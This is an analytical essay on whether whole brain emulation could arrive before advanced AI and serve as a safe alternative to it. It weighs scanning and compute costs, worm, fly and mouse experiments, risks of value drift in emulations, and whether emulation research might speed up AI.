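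Davidad thinks training a large network to predict brain activity would be only a little better than training it to predict words, since it could still go wrong in unfamiliar conditions. With a good enough scan, modellers could calculate what a brain will do from its physical parts instead of extrapolating from its past activity. Sandberg adds that human minds tend to fail in ways people recognise, and that researchers could check whether an emulation's responses have the normal causes. Both advantages shrink whenever modellers use machine learning to fill in something they don't understand, and a model with enough of these learned parts is another learned imitator.

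Extra time might not be enough either. One reader of the discussion expected that today's safety researchers, given a century, would settle on a plausible-sounding wrong answer and get everyone killed. Another thought a century would probably be enough if the problem is solvable. No neuroscientific measurement would settle that disagreement. Davidad doubts that emulation would save the world, which is partly why he no longer works on it.

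### Scanning a brain and learning its rules

An emulation needs both a scan of a particular brain and the rules by which neurons compute and change. The scan is like the weights of an artificial network, and the rules are like the program that runs it.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals another. At roughly 100 bits per synapse, the wiring alone comes to about 2 petabytes. No known method can read this wiring from a living brain, so technicians would have to preserve the brain chemically, cut it up and image the pieces, which means the person dies. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm mapped to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

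Davidad estimated a much lower cost for the imaging. His method swells the tissue elevenfold in every direction so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve the synapses. This expands a brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres to about 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope covering 10,000 cubic micrometres a second would need about 6 million years to image it. Finishing in ten years would require 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. Faster microscopes might reduce that to around $4 billion, but nobody has yet combined their speed with the necessary resolution.

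Imaging with X-rays from a particle accelerator might cost only $3 billion, but it can't easily distinguish one protein from another. Davidad thinks this could rule out the cheap option. He reasons that people react too quickly for chemicals to diffuse further than across a synapse, so everything else in fast thinking must be electrical. Electrical signals depend on the proteins in a neuron's outer membrane, and dozens of kinds probably matter. He put the chance that measuring these proteins would be a serious obstacle at about 70 per cent. X-rays would be enough only if the size and shape of a synapse indicated which proteins it contains, and researchers would have to measure the proteins in some samples to check this.

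The rules by which neurons learn are harder to work out than the wiring between them. Biophysicists have had good equations for decades for how a neuron fires over milliseconds. Learning takes minutes to weeks and involves chains of chemical reactions, genes switching on and new synapses growing. Nobody can watch this at full resolution, because the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. Researchers would have to grow many similar neurons, stimulate them, and preserve each at a different moment. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what is needed, because nobody has worked out the full learning rules for even one type of neuron.

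### An emulation that can't learn

Most brain models fix the connections between neurons at their scanned values instead of modelling how those connections change. The discussion of davidad's plan compares the result to the patient H.M., who could not form new long-term memories after brain surgery. H.M. could still learn some physical skills with practice, but an emulation with frozen connections couldn't. A language model with fixed weights has the same difficulty. Davidad has acknowledged that emulations made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form memories.

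How much this matters depends on how much thinking people can do without changing their brains. One participant guessed that a frozen emulation of a mathematics olympiad medallist, scanned on the way into the exam, would do about as well as the student. A reader answered that the student had done most of the figuring-out in the months of practice beforehand. A frozen copy of a great physicist might know far more string theory than a language model, but it couldn't write the next important paper, because that takes weeks of building new ideas on top of each other.

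I find the reader's point decisive for research, with one exception. If hard problems split into pieces that each take a few minutes, frozen emulations could do the pieces, as people do in imitative amplification. Davidad says that such limited thinking would be enough if problems split this way, but he is very unsure that they do. The strategy would then depend on splitting questions, for which the evidence is mixed, and would need an expensive emulation for work that a language model might do nearly as well.

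### Worms: the wiring diagram mispredicts the signals

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the easiest animal in which to test whether a wiring map is enough to emulate a brain. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its connectome, the map of its neurons and their connections, for nearly forty years, but nobody has a faithful emulation of it. One of the most advanced models reproduces the worm's crawling, but the model's connections do not change and it does not represent any particular worm.

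Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded which other neurons responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head, and found a reliable signal in 1,310 of them, or 6 per cent. They then tested the connectome by comparing these responses with those of a model built from it.

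Pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more. But its predictions of response size had an R² below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. The researchers then optimized the strength and sign of every connection in the model without adding new connections. Agreement improved but was still poor.

Part of the reason is that neurons also release signalling molecules that drift to other neurons without crossing a synapse, and a wiring diagram doesn't show this signalling. When Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that mostly lack it, the connectome predicted the responses somewhat better. They also found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only this way. The neuron RID, for example, set off strong responses in three types of neuron that the model predicted would stay silent, and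 those responses were weak or absent in the mutants.

The experiment has limits. The worms were immobilised and carried so many added genes that they were sluggish even when free. The model also relied on guesses about timing, and wrong guesses would make the connectome seem less predictive than it is. Drifting molecules may matter less in a human brain, where they must travel much further, although mammals use them too. The 6 per cent figure is a lower bound, because the researchers counted only very consistent responses.

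Even so, the result is strong evidence against building an emulation from wiring alone. It is weaker evidence against emulation in general, because the measured signals predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did, and modellers could combine a scan with such measurements. Researchers can activate almost every neuron in a worm's head, but nobody could do that to 86 billion neurons in a living person, so people building a human emulation would have to infer these signals from the brain's structure.

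Worm modellers have begun to use the new data. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* runs the same stimulation experiment on its simulated neurons, so readers can compare the simulated and measured responses. The model in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still leaves out signalling outside synapses.

### What a connectome leaves open

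A connectome would leave much undetermined even if every signal crossed a synapse. Suppose neuron A makes ten synapses onto neuron B, and each adds one unit of excitation. With the same wiring, A can make B fire if B's threshold is eight units but not if it is twelve.

Recording the neurons helps, but often not enough. If A and another neuron, C, always fire together just before B, a recording can't show which of them B is responding to. To find out, an experimenter has to activate A alone. Zanichelli and colleagues report that passive recordings often fail to pin down a model's parameters for reasons like this, and that very few datasets contain both the wiring and the activity of the same animal. No method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

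### Flies: behaviour that the body supplies

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. Eon's chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account.

The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections, all taken from a fly connectome. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the model calculates what the rest of the brain does over the next 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, such as two that steer and one that sets the walking speed. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

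Earlier work with this brain model is good evidence that wiring carries information about function, because the connectome was enough to recover much of the path from sensation to feeding and grooming. But the model sends its commands to body controllers that can already walk, because their developers trained them to imitate real flies. A real fly has more than 1,000 command neurons and an equivalent of the spinal cord, which the model omits. The model also largely lacks learning and internal states such as hunger. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each command affects the body, and they describe the activity of the visual system as "somewhat decorative", since it hardly affects what the simulated fly does.

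Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that a body this capable hides the brain model's mistakes. If the model sends a badly timed signal, the controller still turns it into a neat step. The foundation, which promotes research on emulation, also points out that the fly rarely has more than one sensible thing to do in the virtual world. A short script that makes the fly groom when dusty and eat when it touches sugar might look much the same on video.

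Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and their team at the University of Washington soon demonstrated the problem. They connected the worm's 302-neuron connectome to a virtual fly's body and called the result a *digital sphinx*. They fed signals from the fly's legs into the worm's sensory neurons at random, then used reinforcement learning to train a separate network to turn the worm's motor neuron activity into movements of the fly's six legs. The sphinx walked very much like a fly.

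Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total. The trained network had learned to walk and needed the worm's connectome only as a source of varied activity, so nothing about how either animal's brain works can be learned from the walking. Whenever a trained component connects a brain model to behaviour, matching behaviour is very weak evidence that the model works like the brain.

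The sphinx shows that Eon's demonstration lacks a control with a randomly wired network. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*) that researchers should ask whether such a network could produce the same behaviour. If a scrambled connectome makes the virtual fly feed and groom equally well, the video is no evidence for emulation. The sphinx doesn't prove that the connectome in Eon's fly does nothing, since the two systems connect brain and body differently. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the fly is not "a full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

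### Mice: predicting responses to new kinds of image

The most favourable evidence comes from mice. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in the visual cortex of eight mice as they watched natural videos. They then froze the main part of the network and fitted only the remaining parts to new mice.

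The network predicted how the new mice's neurons would respond to moving dots, flashing spots and patterns of noise, although it had been trained only on natural videos. For drifting striped patches, 16 minutes of video from a new mouse was enough for a typical correlation above 0.55 between predicted and recorded responses, where 1 is the best the noise in the recordings allows. A network trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour to do as well. For the 11 per cent of neurons most sensitive to a pattern's angle, the network typically estimated the preferred angle to within 4 degrees of the measured one.

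The model generalised to new conditions, which every proposal in this reference needs. But a correlation of 0.55 means it explained only about 30 per cent of the variation that a perfect model could. The mice were also watching passively, and the model covers only part of the visual system. It is an artificial network that imitates the neurons' outputs without copying the circuits that produce them, so it is not an emulation. The result may therefore support Wyeth's plan to train a copy of a person partly on brain recordings more than it supports whole brain emulation.

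Wang and colleagues could also use what the network had learned about a neuron's responses to identify which of 11 anatomical types it belonged to. They were right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent by chance. Emulation needs the reverse inference, from anatomy to activity, with much higher accuracy.

### What would be different for an emulated person

A human emulation would have no body, so its developers would have to simulate one or invent signals to replace those from the heart, gut, muscles and skin. Those signals affect mood and attention, so even a perfect copy of the brain could behave strangely. The fly experiments suggest that developers might not notice, because a well-designed virtual body can turn poor commands into normal-looking behavior.

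Running an emulation faster than human speed would isolate it. At five times human speed, it would experience a one-hour meeting as five hours of very slow speech. It would spend most of its time alone or with other emulations, while friends and colleagues fell behind. People have lived through long isolation, but not while everyone they knew slowed down, so there is no human baseline for this experience.

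Slightly wrong learning rules worry me less as a source of obvious breakdown than as a source of gradual change.

A typical neuron receives about 2,000 synapses. If the emulation makes each one 20 per cent too strong or too weak at random, the errors mostly cancel, and the total input is off by less than half a per cent. If a faulty rule makes every synapse 20 per cent too strong, the total input to every neuron is off by 20 per cent.

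This difference helps explain why some people keep their personality after losing a lot of brain tissue, while a small dose of a drug that acts throughout the brain can alter mood, memory or judgement. An emulation with a faulty learning rule might resemble someone who has taken such a drug for years. Its values could change within a year even if it passed an interview on the first day.

Optimists reply that a fault this widespread should also appear in a small cluster of neurons in a dish, where researchers could find and fix it with little effort. That reply is good for faults that are always present but weaker for a mechanism that matters only under stress, during sleep or after months of experience, because researchers would have to know which conditions to test.

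### Animal tests that would expose a failure

Davidad suggests starting with *organoids*, small clusters of human brain cells grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record an organoid's activity while it is alive, then slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan reproduces the recorded activity. But an organoid has no behaviour or memories to preserve, so it can only test the early steps. Sandberg worries that modellers will keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fits. They should therefore settle on a method before they see the recordings.

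A worm can learn, which allows a much better test. Researchers could teach half of a group of worms to expect food from one smell and the other half to expect it from another. A second team would scan the worms without knowing which had learned what, and build an emulation of each. If there were 20 worms, guessing would match every emulation to the smell its worm had learned only about once in a million attempts, so luck would be a poor explanation if all 20 emulations preferred the right smell.

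The result could be negative even if the scan recorded the wiring perfectly. One reader of the discussion of davidad's plan noted that worms store some of what they learn about temperature inside individual neurons, through changes that need new proteins and take several hours. A scan that recorded only connections would miss those memories.

Next, the emulated worms would have to learn something new. Scanning kills the original worms, so researchers can't compare how an emulation and its original learn the same thing. But laboratory worms are almost genetically identical, so researchers could teach the same lesson to living worms with the same upbringing and compare how fast the two groups learn, how soon they forget and which mistakes they make. Differences among the living worms would provide the noise ceiling. The researchers should also silence the same neuron in both groups to check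 whether their behaviour changes in the same way, and repeat all the tests on emulations with scrambled wiring.

The Carboncopies Foundation proposes similar standards for flies. A digital fly should have the same internal sense of direction as a real one, respond differently when its internal state changes, and carry the memories of an individual fly. For a project to emulate humans, the most important test would be whether an emulated mouse could remember a maze it had learned before the scan and keep learning new ones for months afterwards.

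A single failure would not refute emulation, because the scan might have missed an important protein that the next scan could include. Repeated failures would be stronger evidence against it, especially if they continued after researchers had measured every molecule that anyone thought relevant. Emulations that kept old memories but learned incorrectly might still be useful for short tasks, but nobody should trust one for years. Success in worms and flies would be encouraging but not conclusive, since neither animal has anything like a person's values to preserve.

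### Whether emulation could arrive before advanced AI

The strategy could fail even if everything above goes well, because it requires emulation to come before advanced AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the report, has guessed that the first convincing mouse emulation will cost about $1 billion in the 2030s, and that the first human one will cost tens of billions by the late 2040s. He assumes success with a smaller brain first, and even then he thinks the costs could be ten times higher and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. His estimates also seem to be for a generic brain whose connections don't change, which is much less than the strategy needs.

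Language models were already settling famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. For human emulation to come before advanced AI, either AI progress would have to slow sharply or emulation would need far more money and people. Davidad's plan assumed unlimited funding and was estimated, in discussion of it, to cost about $500 billion over 15 years.

Supporters can reply that AI will speed up the work. It already does much of the tracing of neurons in images, which used to take hours of human effort per neuron. But chemical preparation takes weeks, and neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature. Even with very capable AI, one rough estimate allows 3 to 12 months for the learning rules, 2 to 4 for testing on mice and 2 to 4 for the human scan. These steps mostly have to happen in order, so together they would take 7 to 20 months after advanced AI arrives.

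That would be soon enough only if the world paused AI development in the meantime. If a pause has the same chance of collapsing every month and lasts a year on average, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 12 months and a 19 per cent chance of surviving 20. If the average is five years, those chances rise to 82 and 72 per cent. A stable pause would therefore help the strategy more than faster scanning would, and it would also give biological researchers more time.

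The emulations might also be slow and expensive. A model that includes learning needs roughly 3.5 petabytes of memory to hold the state of its synapses, which would fill about 44,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Dropping the weakest synapses might reduce that to 20,000 chips, although nobody has checked how this would affect a realistic brain model. At $2 per chip per hour, running one emulation on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour.

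Adding chips doesn't speed up an emulation much. The model updates its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At five times human speed, it has 20 microseconds for each update, and the calculations take about 11. At ten times human speed, it would have only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the calculations alone, and the chips also need time to exchange signals. An emulation at five times human speed would cost about $70 million for each year the emulated person experiences. A trusted team could do a century of research in a few months only with much better hardware or much simpler models of neurons.

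Developers could train a smaller network to imitate the emulation and run that instead. The network might need far less compute, but it would be a learned copy of the person, so it would bring back the uncertainties about long-term behaviour that emulation was supposed to avoid.

### Whether partial success would speed up AI

Some critics think research on emulation is harmful unless it succeeds completely. They argue that neuroscientists will understand parts of the brain well enough to copy them before anyone can emulate a whole person. For example, neuroscientists may learn how neurons change as a person picks up a new idea long before they can reproduce anyone's character, and an AI company could use that discovery straight away. An efficient way to keep learning is the most useful missing piece for emulation, and AI developers also want it very much.

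Secrecy would be difficult because the project would need thousands of people with many kinds of expertise. Avoiding research on learning would be safer, but the resulting emulations could not learn. On this view, filling the gaps with machine learning makes matters worse, because it can make a system more capable without making it more like the person.

Proponents can answer that neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. By one rough calculation, spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Critics respond that the brain's learning rules haven't been available to copy yet, so neuroscience's small contribution so far is poor evidence of what would happen once they were. Mapping the brain's connections without studying how they change may avoid most of the danger, and even some critics of emulation think this work could be helpful.

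The argument that emulation research would speed up AI is strongest if that research advances quickly while AI still lacks something important. It is weak if AI reaches the same abilities first by other methods, because the discoveries would then add little, but emulation would also arrive too late for the original strategy. Researchers could check early whether new findings about learning in worms and flies improve artificial networks. If such findings regularly produced large gains while emulated animals still failed to keep their memories, the research would be increasing the danger from AI faster than it was progressing toward human emulations who could reduce it.
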